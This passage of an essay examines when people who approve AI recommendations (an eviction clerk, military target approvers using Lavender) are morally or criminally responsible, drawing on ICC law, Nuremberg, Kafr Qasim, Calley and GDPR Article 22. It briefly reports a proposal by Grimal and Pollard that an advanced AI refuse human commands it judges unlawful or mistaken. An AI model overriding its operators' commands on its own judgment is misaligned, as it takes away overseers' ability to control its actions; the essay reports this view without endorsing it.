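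Attributionism seems closer to how we judge people we know. If a friend forgets that you are in hospital, "I never thought about it" isn't much of an excuse. But attributionism is harder to apply to routine approvals, because routinisation, as Kelman described it, can stop even a caring person from asking questions. An approver's failure to ask them is therefore weak evidence that she doesn't care about the answers.

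### Accepting a job in which checking is impossible

In a 1983 paper, the philosopher Holly Smith used the term "benighting act" for a choice that causes a person's later ignorance. Her example is a doctor who neglects his medical journals and so never learns that too much oxygen can blind premature babies. He later gives a baby a harmful dose, believing that he is helping.

The doctor is to blame for not reading the journal. It is less clear whether he is also to blame for blinding the baby. When he treated the baby, he was doing what he thought best, and an equally lazy colleague who never treated a premature baby made the same bad choice not to read without hurting anyone. But reading the journal would have prevented exactly this injury, so it seems odd to blame the doctor only for not reading it.

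Suppose the housing office hires a second clerk, Daniel. At his interview, the manager tells him that he will clear ninety cases a morning without seeing the tenants' letters. Daniel thinks it would be wrong to take part in evicting people that way, but he needs the money and takes the job. A month later he approves the eviction of a tenant much like Mr Haddad.

Accepting the job was a benighting act. Daniel believed it was wrong, so he is open to blame for it even on Rosen's and Zimmerman's views, though needing the money may reduce the blame. If he had assumed that somebody else read the letters, Rosen and Zimmerman would excuse him unless he was to blame for that assumption.

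Anna may never have made such a choice. Perhaps she started with thirty cases a morning and full access to the files, and the city then raised the number twice and moved the letters to another system. Each change was small, and she never decided to stop checking. This gradual change is probably more common than a single decision, and it is harder to assess under a theory that traces blame to a specific moment of wrongdoing.

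Smith's doctor has no idea that he has missed something when he gives the oxygen, but Anna and Daniel know, each time they click "Approve", that the tenant may have written a letter they can't read. So we can ask whether they are to blame for taking that risk when they click, without looking for an earlier wrong.

### What the International Criminal Court requires

Criminal law distinguishes several ways of acting despite a risk, and the differences determine which approvers a court could convict. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets a high standard. Article 30 requires both intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise.

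Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, explains these terms. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it will happen "in the ordinary course of events". She has knowledge of a circumstance, such as a man's civilian status, if she is aware that it exists. The judges in the 2009 case against the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba took this to mean something close to certainty. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reports that the court kept this strict reading in the later case against Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader.

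The table applies the main states of mind to someone who approves a strike on a man who is in fact a civilian.

| State of mind | What the approver thinks | Enough under Article 30? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | She wants to kill a civilian | Yes |
| Near certainty | She is practically sure he is a civilian | Yes |
| Dolus eventualis | He may be a civilian, and she accepts killing one if so | Not on the court's present reading |
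| Recklessness | She sees a serious, unjustified risk that he is a civilian but hopes he isn't | No |
| Wilful blindness | He is very probably a civilian, and she avoids the file so that she can deny knowing | Unsettled |
| Negligence | She doesn't think about the risk, though a careful person would | No |

Tim McFarland, a legal scholar whom Coco discusses, has proposed counting wilful blindness as knowledge. Coco found no ICC judgment that had endorsed this, and thinks a court might still find that the approver did not intend to attack civilians. The proposal also covers few approvers, because wilful blindness requires both a high probability that the person is a civilian and a wish to be able to deny knowing. To save time, the Israeli army reportedly did not check whom some of its strikes had killed. That is a bad reason for not checking, but it is not a wish to be able to deny knowing.

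To convict someone of attacking civilians, prosecutors must also prove that the accused intended civilians to be the object of the attack. B., the officer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets, would say that he meant to attack militants. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) describes the resulting "responsibility gap", in which a person relies on an algorithm and nobody has the state of mind that the crime requires.

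A separate war crime covers attacks on lawful targets that do clearly excessive harm to civilians. According to Coco, a note to the court's rules requires the accused to have personally judged the harm excessive. An approver who never weighs the harm hasn't made that judgement, so she runs less risk of conviction than one who weighs it and approves the attack anyway. This gives approvers an incentive not to think about such harm, even though thinking about it is their job.

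### Bo's argument for punishing risk-taking

Marta Bo tried to narrow this gap in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), which covers attacks in which software helps choose the targets. She argues that courts should read the crime of attacking civilians to include dolus eventualis and recklessness, because these would better describe what is wrong with knowingly accepting that an AI-assisted attack may kill civilians.

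There is a precedent for this. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, makes it a crime to attack civilians "wilfully". The ICRC's commentary on the protocol takes that word to include recklessness, and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did the same. An approver who foresaw a mistake and went ahead might therefore be guilty before one court and innocent before another. (Israel and the United States have ratified neither the protocol nor the Rome Statute.)

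But Bo found that even under the lower standards, the operator would not be to blame in most cases where people and machines work together. The Asser Institute (2021), where she works, attributes this to the way AI changes the "cognitive environment" in which people act. Both standards require the approver to be aware of the risk, but an approver may miss it if the screen shows a confident answer and nothing that might contradict it.

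B. may be one of the exceptions. By his account, everyone knew Lavender was wrong about one time in ten, so he can't say the risk never occurred to him. Bo's finding applies better to an approver whose commanders told her only that the system was excellent.

Bo (2022) points out in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the laws of war require attackers to verify their targets, but that neither treaty makes failing to verify a crime in itself. A prosecutor has to show that the failure led to an unlawful attack and that the accused had the necessary state of mind.

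An operator who can only veto an attack is also difficult to blame, because all she did was fail to stop it. Most national laws treat failing to act as equal to acting if the person had a duty to act. The Rome Statute's drafters deleted a clause on omissions, and scholars disagree about how the Statute treats them as a result. Even where omissions count, the person must have been able to act, according to the Asser Institute (2023). The less time an army gives an operator to veto an attack, the harder it is to convict her for failing to do so.

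### Automation bias as an excuse

Coco, a lecturer at the University of Essex, asks whether an approver is to blame if automation bias made them unaware of the risk. In his example, a drone misidentifies a civilian car as an enemy military vehicle and prompts its operator for permission to fire, which she gives.

She has made a mistake of fact. In ICC law, such a mistake leads to acquittal if it means she lacked the required intent or knowledge. An honest mistake is enough even if it is unreasonable, although a court may doubt the honesty of a very unreasonable one. So the more completely she trusted the machine, the stronger her defence. Coco thinks the mistake would usually defeat a charge of recklessness too, because someone who is sure the machine is right doesn't see a risk.

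That leaves negligence, which doesn't depend on noticing the risk. Coco suggests that lawmakers consider new offences based on negligence, or even on no mental element, perhaps with lower sentences. He hopes this would make operators more careful. He cites early studies in which automation bias fell when people had to account for their decisions, but notes that the evidence is disputed.

Such an offence would do more harm than good for an approver like Anna. She can't become more careful about letters she can't open, and charging her would add a criminal penalty to the misplaced blame that the term "moral crumple zone" describes. The offence is fair only if the approver had the means to discover the mistake. Coco appears to agree, since he wants to hold people accountable for errors when they had the tools to exercise control.

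The excuse of an honest mistake also protects the approver's superiors. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander can be guilty of failing to prevent crimes that he should have known about. Coco notes that this normally requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. If the approver made an honest mistake, she committed no crime that her commander could be guilty of failing to prevent. To convict the commander, prosecutors would then have to prove that he himself had the required intent and knowledge.

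An approver who trusts the machine too much may still be aware of the risk. Coco cites research in which pilots relied too heavily on systems such as engine-fire detectors, even after learning that the systems could be wrong. If a prosecutor proved that an approver knew in general that the system could be wrong, the court would have to decide whether that amounted to awareness of a risk in the particular case.

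### Bo and Heller on mistakes in war

Heller (2023), an international lawyer, accepts that there is an accountability gap for autonomous weapons but points out that the same gap exists for human soldiers. A soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance because he honestly believes it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, even if his belief is grossly negligent. The same is true of a drone operator who mistakes mourners at a funeral for Taliban fighters. In Heller's view, the gap is an objection to autonomous weapons only if they would make more such mistakes than people do.

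He adds that involving more people can make it easier to find someone responsible. An officer may not know that a weapon confuses police uniforms with military ones, but the programmer who tested it may know, and a court could then convict the programmer.

In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) agrees that the law already excuses many mistakes but doesn't accept that it has to. She thinks comparing human errors with machine errors is misleading, because most armies combine people and software and each influences the other's mistakes. Calling the result a "mistake" can also hide failures of the whole system, as can calling the failures before the Minab strike an "accumulation".

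Bo expects courts to move from asking whom the accused wanted to kill to asking what risks the accused could foresee. When she wrote, nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an AI targeting system. She also worries that courts will make the operator a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over, as happened to some pilots after accidents in highly automated aircraft.

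Heller, who was advising the ICC's prosecutor on war crimes at the time, answered her in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He argues that automation bias is a problem only if the machine's recommendations are inaccurate. If they are accurate, the danger is "undertrust", or people rejecting good advice. This is true, but it doesn't help an approver who knows the system is wrong one time in ten. He doesn't return to the accountability gap in his answer.

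Heller is right that criminal law excuses honest human mistakes, and that excuse covers many civilian deaths. He cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another of 50% for Afghanistan alone. But the soldier in his example had no warning that the vehicle might be an ambulance, whereas an approver who knows the system's error rate knows before each approval that the system might be wrong. Heller himself writes that an operator could "hardly plead ignorance" if he kept using an autonomous weapon that he knew had behaved unpredictably before.

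### Knowing about the list and knowing about the case

Suppose each recommendation has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the rate the army reportedly found for Lavender. An approver can then be 90% sure that any one name is right. If she approves a hundred names, the chance that all of them are right is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%, so she can be almost certain that at least one is wrong and should expect about ten to be. The chance of at least one error passes 50% at the seventh approval and 99% at the forty-fourth.

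So she knows that somebody on the list is a civilian, but she doesn't know who. She can reasonably hold her beliefs, just as the writer of a long book can reasonably believe every sentence in it and also believe that it contains a mistake somewhere. Philosophers call this the preface paradox.

Her lawyer would argue that each approval should be judged separately. He would say that she thought each man was probably a militant, so she was never aware of attacking a civilian, and that making a hundred such approvals doesn't show she had the required knowledge for any of them.

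A prosecutor could reply with the example of a shopkeeper who learns that one of his hundred jars of jam contains poison. He can't tell which, and he sells them all. Each customer had a 99% chance of getting a safe jar, yet nobody would believe him if he said he didn't know he would poison someone. It doesn't matter that he sold the jars one by one or that he couldn't name the victim. The victim's identity can also be irrelevant under the law of war crimes. Coco notes that someone who attacks one civilian while believing that the machine is targeting another still intends to attack a civilian.

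The prosecutor's argument is strong, but it assumes that the errors are independent. If they come in clusters, for example because one outdated phone directory produced dozens of wrong names, many lists will contain no errors and a few will contain a lot. An approver who handles a single list can then be much less sure that it includes a civilian.

The argument could also imply that people are guilty when we don't think they are. A surgeon who performs 500 operations, each with a 1% risk of death, can be more than 99% sure that at least one patient will die, but we don't accuse her of knowingly killing anyone. Heller similarly argues that in a long war, at least one normally reliable missile will probably malfunction and kill civilians, but the soldier who fires it is not guilty if he had no reason to suspect that particular missile.

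The surgeon's patients agreed to the operation and expected to benefit from it, whereas the men on the list did neither. She had also done what she could to find out who was likely to die. If she had skipped a five-minute test that would have identified most of them, we would judge her very differently. Being nearly certain that a list contains wrong names therefore doesn't by itself make an approver blameworthy. It also matters whether the approver could have found those names, or held the list back until someone else had.

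This suggests that knowing about the list as a whole doesn't amount to knowing about a particular case, but it can still be evidence of how the approver treated each case. She can be reckless whatever she knows about the list, because a 10% chance that a man is a civilian is a serious risk by itself, and it is unjustified if a feasible check would have reduced it. Knowing about the list mainly removes the excuse that she hoped for the best, since she can honestly hope that one man is a militant but can't seriously hope that all hundred are. By approving them all, she accepts that some civilians will die, which is close to dolus eventualis.

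Article 30 may require more than that. A court could hold that her near certainty about the list meets the standard of knowledge, but it would still have to find that she intended civilians to be the object of an attack. The case would be stronger against whoever allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence, because that person made one decision about thousands of people and could have ordered better checks.

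Anna knows even less than B., because nobody has told her how often her software is wrong. If the city has measured the error rate and kept it from the clerks, they have a better excuse, but the city has also withheld their best reason to stop.

### What the rule about doubt adds

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat them as one. Holding fire is therefore the default, and believing that someone is probably a militant may not be enough to make an attack lawful.

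The rule can't mean that any doubt forbids an attack, or armies could hardly fight. When Britain ratified the protocol, it said it understood the rule to cover only substantial doubt that remains after an assessment of the available information. People could disagree about whether a 10% chance of error is substantial. But if an approver knows only that figure, it applies equally to everyone on the list, so the rule protects either all of them or none.

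If the rule protects none of the men on the list, it is useless in a case where about ten in every hundred are civilians who need it. If it protects all of them, the army has to do more checking before it attacks anyone on the list, though analysts can still use the software's output to decide where to start. The extra checking also fits the British condition, because someone who has only listened to a man's voice has not assessed the available information about him. A real check will remove the doubt about some men and increase it about others.

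In the case of the Croatian commander Tihomir Blaškić, however, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges held that the rule governs how soldiers should behave, and that the prosecution at a criminal trial still has to prove that the victim was a civilian. An approver can therefore break the rule repeatedly without committing a provable crime. The rule mainly affects moral blame, because an approver who knows it can't defend herself by saying that each man was more likely than not a militant.

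Anna's office has no such rule, but the city could write one. Under it, if a clerk couldn't find out why a tenant had stopped paying, the tenant would keep his lease until somebody did.

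## When a wrong is obvious enough to require refusal

Until the city writes such a rule, Anna has to judge for herself when a recommendation is so wrong that she must refuse it. Soldiers have long had the same problem with orders. When soldiers have pleaded that they were only following orders, courts have mainly asked whether they could have refused and whether they should have seen that the orders were criminal.

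### Nuremberg and the cost of refusing

The charter of the International Military Tribunal, which tried leading Nazis at Nuremberg, ruled out superior orders as a defence but let the judges consider them in sentencing. The judges added that the true test was "whether moral choice was in fact possible". They did not explain how much pressure it takes to remove a choice.

American judges had to work that out in later trials in the same city. In the case against managers of the chemical company I.G. Farben, the Nuernberg Military Tribunal took the test to mean that an order is a complete defence if it leaves a person no moral choice but to comply. The tribunal relied on the trial of the steel and coal magnate Friedrich Flick and five associates, in which four defendants had successfully pleaded necessity to forced labour charges.

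The Einsatzgruppen were mobile units that murdered Jews and others in occupied Eastern Europe. In the trial of their commanders, the Nuernberg Military Tribunal said that someone who pleads duress must show that obeying did not cause disproportionately more harm than refusing would have. A subordinate who kills a person he knows to be innocent therefore has no excuse if he risked only "a few days of confinement" by refusing. He also has no excuse for continuing once the threat has passed.

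A threat of death is harder to judge. Dražen Erdemović, who helped shoot prisoners near Srebrenica in 1995, said he would have been killed with them if he had refused. Most of the appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held that even a threat of death was not a complete defence to killing innocent people. Ceccaroni (2026) notes that this was stricter than the approach some earlier courts had taken.

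Approvers usually risk far less, such as a bad appraisal or the loss of a job. Under the Einsatzgruppen standard, neither would excuse approving a strike on someone the approver knows is a civilian. We can weigh the harms in the same way for Anna's evictions, though they are not war crimes. Having to defend a rejection in writing does not excuse evicting a tenant she knows should keep his home. Losing her job is more serious, and if she has children to support, it might be as bad for her family as the eviction would be for the tenant's.

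That comparison changes if we count more than one tenant. If the software is wrong about one tenant in thirty, Anna approves about three wrongful evictions a morning, or 600 over 200 working mornings, which is far worse than one person losing her job.

In the tribunal's example, the subordinate *knows* that his victim is innocent. An approver rarely has this kind of knowledge, so she may be free to refuse without realizing that she should.

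### The black flag over Kafr Qasim

On 29 October 1956, the day Israel invaded Sinai, an Israeli colonel brought forward the nightly curfew on Arab villages near the Jordanian border. Labourers from Kafr Qasim were still at work and did not know about the change. JTA's *Eight Israeli Policemen Convicted for Killing of Kafr Kassem Arabs* reports that Major Shmuel Malinki of the Border Police ordered the curfew enforced "without mercy". His men shot villagers as they came home. The Conversation's *Remembering the Palestinians murdered at Kafr Qasim six decades ago* reports that they killed 49 people, 23 of them children, and that two other units ignored the same order.

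The court tried eleven policemen and convicted eight, according to the Israeli archive Akevot, which credits the presiding judge, Benjamin Halevy, with the "black flag" test. Under this test, the unlawfulness of an order must be like a black flag flying above it, piercing the eye and revolting the heart of anyone who isn't blind or corrupt. A fault that only a lawyer would notice is not enough. A soldier must disobey such a plainly unlawful order and is criminally responsible if he doesn't.

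Two of the three units ignored the order, so refusing was evidently possible, and ordinary policemen could see that they should. Time's *Israel Day of Atonement* reports that Halevy spared the convicted men a life sentence partly because all of them had "acted as instruments" of an order they had not initiated. Another court acquitted the colonel, Issachar Shadmi, of murder and fined him ten Israeli cents for exceeding his authority.

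Just Security's *The Legal Takeover of the Manifestly Unlawful Order Doctrine in Israel* distinguishes two meanings of "manifestly unlawful": clearly illegal and morally repulsive. If a colonel tells her driver to break the speed limit to reach a routine appointment on time, the order is clearly illegal but not morally repulsive. Lawyers are better than soldiers at recognising illegality, but no better at recognising what is morally repulsive.

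People who know the main facts can also disagree about whether there is a black flag over an order. In May 2023 an Israeli airstrike killed three senior members of Islamic Jihad and ten civilians, including three children. Eli Bachar, a former legal adviser to Israel's security service, thought there was a black flag over the order, because commanders had not denied knowing that about ten civilians would die. Ran Goren, a former deputy commander of the air force, had said a few days earlier that there was none. He argued that pilots can rely on the lawyers who cleared a mission and need not look for a flag, because their conscience would alert them to a real one anyway. The Just Security article gives a reason to doubt this, which is that pilots who routinely leave the question to lawyers, and who rarely see the people below, may stop reacting at all. An approver who sees only a reference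 number has even less to react to.

### Calley and the person of ordinary sense

On 16 March 1968, Lieutenant William Calley's platoon entered the Vietnamese village of My Lai. Intelligence reports had predicted a veteran enemy battalion and no civilians. The soldiers met no hostile fire and found only unarmed men, women and children, whom they rounded up. Calley and one of his men then shot them in groups. A court martial convicted Calley of murdering 22 people. He said his captain had ordered the killings, which the captain denied.

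At Calley's trial, the judge instructed the court that an order excuses a soldier unless he knew it was unlawful or "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known in the circumstances. Calley's lawyers wanted a more lenient test, under which the illegality would have to be plain even to a person of "the commonest understanding". Writing for the US Court of Military Appeals in *United States v. William L. Calley, Jr*, Quinn (1973) accepted that soldiers in combat cannot be expected to make refined legal judgements. But he held that even the most ignorant man in the army must be presumed to know that he may not kill unresisting captives.

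Chief Judge Darden, dissenting in *United States v. Calley*, called the standard too strict for combat, partly because it allows severe punishment of people whose training inclines them not to challenge their superiors. An approver could make a similar complaint if her employer trained her to trust the software and a court then judged her by the standards of someone without that training.

According to the reports about My Lai, an enemy battalion held the village and the civilians had left. The soldiers there could see that this was wrong. Private James Dursi refused to shoot, and Specialist Robert Maples refused to hand over his machine gun. But an approver in an office who had only the reports would have had no reason to object. Because the Calley standard refers to what an ordinary person would know *in the circumstances*, an organisation can make a wrong less obvious by showing its approvers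 less.

### The three conditions of Article 33

Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, an order excuses someone only if all three of these conditions hold:

- she was under a legal obligation to obey it;
- she did not know that it was unlawful;
- it was not manifestly unlawful.

Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the defence of superior orders applies mainly to war crimes. Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium* describes this as a compromise between states that wanted no such defence and states, chiefly the United States, that were concerned about their own soldiers.

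War crimes are also the hardest crimes to recognise. Vallini (2026) explains in *Guidance Orders, Coercive Orders* that war permits a great deal of violence, and a war crime consists in using too much or directing it at the wrong people. Telling the difference takes judgement. For example, an American tribunal at Nuremberg declined to convict German generals for using prisoners of war to build fortifications, because the law on the point was unclear. A strike on a misidentified civilian can differ from a lawful strike only in who the target is.

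The International Criminal Court first considered Article 33, which covers the defence of superior orders, in 2024, in three pages of its 822-page judgment on Al Hassan, a member of the armed group that had ruled Timbuktu. The judges held that the defence is available only to people who commit a crime, not to those who assist or contribute to one. An analyst who approves a name for a target list might count as a contributor. If so, and if later judges follow this ruling, she could not plead superior orders, even though she is further from the strike than the pilot and may find it harder to see what is wrong. Vallini finds this result paradoxical, and the Articles of War piece argues that nothing in the drafting history supports it.

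### Why American law presumes that orders are lawful

In the same trial of German generals, known as the High Command case, the tribunal held that a subordinate need not screen his superiors' orders for questionable points of law. Unless he has specific knowledge to the contrary, he may presume that someone checked their legality before issuing them. An army could hardly function if every soldier sought a legal opinion before obeying an order. The Pentagon's manual on the laws of war cites this part of the judgment, according to War on the Rocks' *Guardians or Guardrails*.

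Under the American rules for courts martial, a soldier may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and disobeys it "at the peril of the subordinate", unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. Maurer (2026), in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, points out that disobeying a lawful order is an offence, but obeying an unlawful one is not in itself an offence. A soldier who obeys can still be guilty of the crime she was ordered to commit.

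The table shows what this means for a soldier who doubts an order but does not know that it is unlawful.

| The order was in fact | If she obeyed | If she refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No offence | Guilty of disobedience |
| Unlawful, but not obviously | Excused | Not guilty, if the military judge agrees that it was unlawful |
| Obviously unlawful | Not excused | Not guilty |

A soldier who has ruled out an obvious crime takes no legal risk by obeying an order, but refusing is safe only if a judge later agrees with her. The presumption that orders are lawful therefore makes obedience the default, even for a conscientious soldier who suspects that something is wrong.

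According to *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful orders* (Sergio, 2026), an Italian soldier who thinks an order breaks the rules must tell the superior who gave it and explain why. If the superior confirms the order, the soldier must carry it out unless it is manifestly criminal. This rule prompts the superior to reconsider, and objecting is a smaller decision for the soldier than refusing outright. But if the superior confirms every doubtful order without thinking, the objection achieves little.

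Maurer, a former army lawyer, suggests from experience that soldiers are less likely to question an order if it comes from someone of high rank, concerns a routine task, or comes from someone they trust. People approving AI decisions from a queue are also doing a routine task, and they often trust the system. Maurer wants Congress to make clear that none of these factors is enough by itself to infer that an order is lawful. He would also make it an offence to fail to disobey an unlawful order. A soldier unsure whether an order was lawful could then be convicted for either obeying or disobeying it, unless the law also protected honest mistakes both ways.

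### Whether a recommendation is an order

The presumption applies to orders, and a recommendation is not obviously an order. The Just Security article uses Joseph Raz's account of the difference. If a friend advises you to take the train, you weigh her advice with your other reasons and decide. An order is supposed to replace that weighing, so a soldier acts on it without reconsidering whether it is a good idea.

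By this standard, "Terminate" on Anna's screen and a name on a target list are both advice. Nobody is legally obliged to obey a database, so an approver who relied on the output alone would fail the first condition of Article 33. Vallini also thinks the defence requires a rigid hierarchy in which the subordinate has no discretion. On that view, the more discretion an army or other employer says an approver had over the final decision, the harder it is for her to plead that she was only obeying.

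The presumption of lawfulness does not apply to the software's output either. It rests on the assumption that a superior has checked the legality of an order before giving it. When software produces a name, the approver may be the first person able to consider whether that particular man is a lawful target.

Although the software's output is not an order, a commander may order the staff to use the software, clear the list by midnight and skip the underlying intelligence. That order may bind the approver, so she could invoke Article 33 for following it, and a court would have to decide whether the instruction to rely on the software was manifestly unlawful. If the commander only allowed the staff to skip the intelligence, an approver who skipped it would have a weaker defence, because she was free to review it.

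Vallini distinguishes two effects of an order. An order guides a person by telling her what to do in a confusing situation, which relieves her of some of the responsibility. It also coerces her, through trained obedience or the threat of punishment. In an approval queue, the software's output provides the guidance and the commander's instruction provides the coercion. An approver may therefore feel that she is following an order to strike a particular man, although nobody has given that order.

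In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard ask whether a future AI could give orders to soldiers, but they are more interested in how AI should respond to human orders. They propose that an advanced AI should refuse human commands that are unlawful or mistaken. That might stop some bad orders, but it wouldn't help a person who is asked to approve the AI's own mistaken recommendation.

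### A duty to check

Walker-Munro argues in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* that soldiers keep their duty to disobey when an order relies on an autonomous system, but need to do more to fulfil it. They may presume that an order is lawful if it is not clearly illegal and comes from a superior acting within their competence. They must still be alert to the possibility that the order is unlawful, and be willing to ask.

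He thinks that before anyone gives an order, soldiers should learn how the system reaches its recommendations and take reasonable steps to confirm its output, for example with satellite pictures or observers on the ground. How much he expects of them depends on their rank, their experience and whether there is an emergency. He also warns that a system's good record does not guarantee that it is right this time.

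Australian law seems to leave room for a duty to check. It excuses a member of the forces who obeyed an unlawful order only if he didn't know, and could not reasonably be expected to have known, that it was unlawful. He might reasonably be expected to have known if a quick check would have revealed the wrong, even if it wasn't obvious at first sight.

Walker-Munro applies the duty to disobey to mistakes of fact but not mistakes of morality, so it would not protect someone who refused a lawful attack on grounds of conscience. A duty to check, like the negligence offence Coco suggests, is fair only if the approver can check, and Anna could only report that she can't see the letters.

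How this would work during an operation is still unsettled. In 2026 The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, published an article by someone who describes having "been in the room". In its scenario, an ally's software recommends a target at 2.47 a.m. with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty to advise. The article reports that published Australian doctrine contains no settled standard for such a recommendation, so the commander invents a procedure on the spot. The strike goes well, which the article attributes to luck.

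It then offers five draft procedures for units to try:

- The operator states the recommendation, the confidence score, the model and the source of the data, and the commander repeats each one.
- Staff flag recommendations that rest on doubtful data.
- A second person must authorise the riskier strikes.
- The legal officer asks five set questions, including whether there is enough evidence without the AI.
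- The unit reviews each strike afterwards.

These would help, though five questions in thirty seconds leaves six seconds for each question and its answer. A bigger problem is that none of the procedures specifies which answer should stop a strike. A flag for doubtful data, for instance, changes the paperwork and the later review but lets the strike go ahead. The article ends with a message to its readers, "You can say no." A commander at 2.47 a.m. presumably already knows that she can refuse and needs to know when she must.

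### Three recommendations

Suppose an army approver receives three recommendations to strike someone at home.

The first record gives the target's age as four. The reviewer doesn't need a lawyer or more evidence to refuse, because anyone with ordinary sense knows that a small child is not a lawful target. If she approves, she can't defend herself by saying that she trusted the software or that her commander would have disciplined her for refusing.

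The second target shares a name with a known militant. The software rates the match at 58%, the name is one of the most common in the city, and the file contains nothing else. He might be the militant, so the order isn't criminal on its face. According to Sergio, an order is manifestly criminal when people can recognise it as criminal at once, without further investigation, and this file needs further investigation. Most people would agree that killing him was plainly wrong if the match were 2%, but at 58% some would want to reject the strike and others would want to ask for more evidence. Halevy did not mean wrongs that divide sensible people in this way. The approver should certainly ask for more evidence, but under the Italian rule she might have to go ahead if her superior confirmed the order.

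The third file looks excellent, with a photograph, a confidence of 0.94 and months of calls between the target's phone and known militants. All of this is true of the militant, but last week he gave the phone to his brother, and the brother is the one at home. Even a careful reader would find nothing suspicious in the file. Walker-Munro's duty to check might save the brother, but only if the approver checks who has the phone now. If she asks for more evidence and receives another report based on the same phone, she will be more confident but still won't know that the brother has it.

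Only the case of the child is obvious enough to require refusal. The army also needs an approver least for that mistake, because a line of code could block every record with an age under sixteen. Once the army has added that line, nearly all the wrong recommendations that reach the approver will resemble the second and third cases, so refusing every obvious wrong would protect almost nobody.

### When the practice is wrong but no single case looks wrong

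Another approach is to judge the practice of approving cases without checking them, rather than each approval separately. Suppose a hospital tells its nurses to save time by no longer checking patients' wristbands before giving injections. Most injections would still go to the right patient, and a nurse might never give one that was obviously wrong. But any nurse could see that the instruction was wrong without knowing which patient would get the wrong drug.

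The same argument applies to target lists. An approver who can't tell whether a particular man is a civilian may still know that about one in ten men on the list is, that nobody else looks at the individual files, and that a feasible check would find many of the mistakes. If she knows all three, she can see without an expert or further investigation that she should not approve the list unchecked. She has to refuse the commander's order to approve it without checking.

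Older cases give some support for this. The order at Kafr Qasim was a general rule about anyone found outdoors, and the policemen applied it to each group of villagers who came home. In 1944 German forces shot 335 people in the Ardeatine Caves near Rome as a reprisal. Sergio quotes the Italian courts as finding the order manifestly criminal because of the disproportionate number of victims, how the Germans selected them and how they carried out the execution. The number of victims and the method of selection are facts about the whole operation. But the men who fired could also see that each killing was wrong, so the courts did not have to decide what would follow if each act had looked justified on its own.

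The best objection is that a reckless practice and a sound one can look the same to the person who carries out the last step. Ekelhof's F-16 pilot doesn't check the target either, and he is right not to, because other people have spent weeks on it. An approver who is told to skip the checks may assume she is in the same position. The High Command judgment allows her to presume that her superiors have done their part, and Goren makes the same argument for pilots. She would have to investigate her own organisation to find out whether they have, and a wrong is not manifest if it takes an investigation to discover.

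This objection succeeds for approvers who don't know what happens before a case reaches them. The Just Security article describes how dividing an attack among an intelligence officer, a lawyer, a squadron commander and a pilot lets each of them avoid feeling responsible for the whole. A practice divided this way can be terrible without being obviously wrong to anyone who carries out one part of it. The people who designed it don't have this excuse, because they decided what each person would check. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) argue that courts should adapt the rules on command responsibility and on helping others commit crimes, in order to close the accountability gap that decision-support systems create.

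The objection fails for an approver who knows that nobody else is checking. B., the officer who checked Lavender's targets, was close to this situation if his account is accurate. He could still argue that a 10% error rate was acceptable in that war, or that human analysts had done no better. Either argument might justify using the software to find suspects, but not skipping a feasible check that would have taken some civilians off the target list.

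Many approvers fall between these two cases because they suspect that nobody checks but have never asked. Asking about a practice takes far less time than investigating every case. Anna can't look into ninety tenants by noon, but she can ask her manager once, "Who reads the tenants' letters before I get the file?" If a colleague reads them all, she is more like the pilot than she feared. If nobody does, she can no longer presume that somebody has dealt with them. If her manager refuses to answer, she remains in doubt but has a reason to put the question in writing.

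Refusing a practice usually has worse consequences for the reviewer than refusing one case. If Anna rejects a single file, she has to fill in a form. If she declines to approve any eviction until someone has read the letters, she may lose her job, and the city may replace her with Daniel. She can reasonably begin by objecting in writing and giving the city a little time to respond. But if the city does nothing and she carries on, she should weigh her salary against the harm of all the mistaken evictions she expects to approve, not just one.

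## How the law tests human review in civil decisions

Mr Haddad may never find out what Anna knew when she approved his eviction after fifteen seconds, or what she risked by speaking up. If he challenged the eviction under European data-protection law, his lawyer would start with the simpler question of whether a person made the decision at all.

Special safeguards apply when a machine decides alone. If any click counted as human involvement, an organisation could avoid all of them by paying a clerk to click "Approve". Courts and regulators have therefore had to find out what reviewers do before they approve a decision. They don't all look at the same evidence, so a review can pass one test and fail another.

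### What Article 22 forbids

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read the article as a prohibition in principle, which organisations must respect even if nobody complains.

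The article allows such decisions in three situations: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the result. It must also tell people that a machine is deciding and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

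The weak point of Article 22 is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but doesn't specify how much a person has to do for a decision to fall outside it. If Anna's click counts as human involvement, the article doesn't cover the eviction, and Mr Haddad loses the right to have somebody look at his case afterwards, even if Anna's review was worthless.

### A score on which a bank draws strongly

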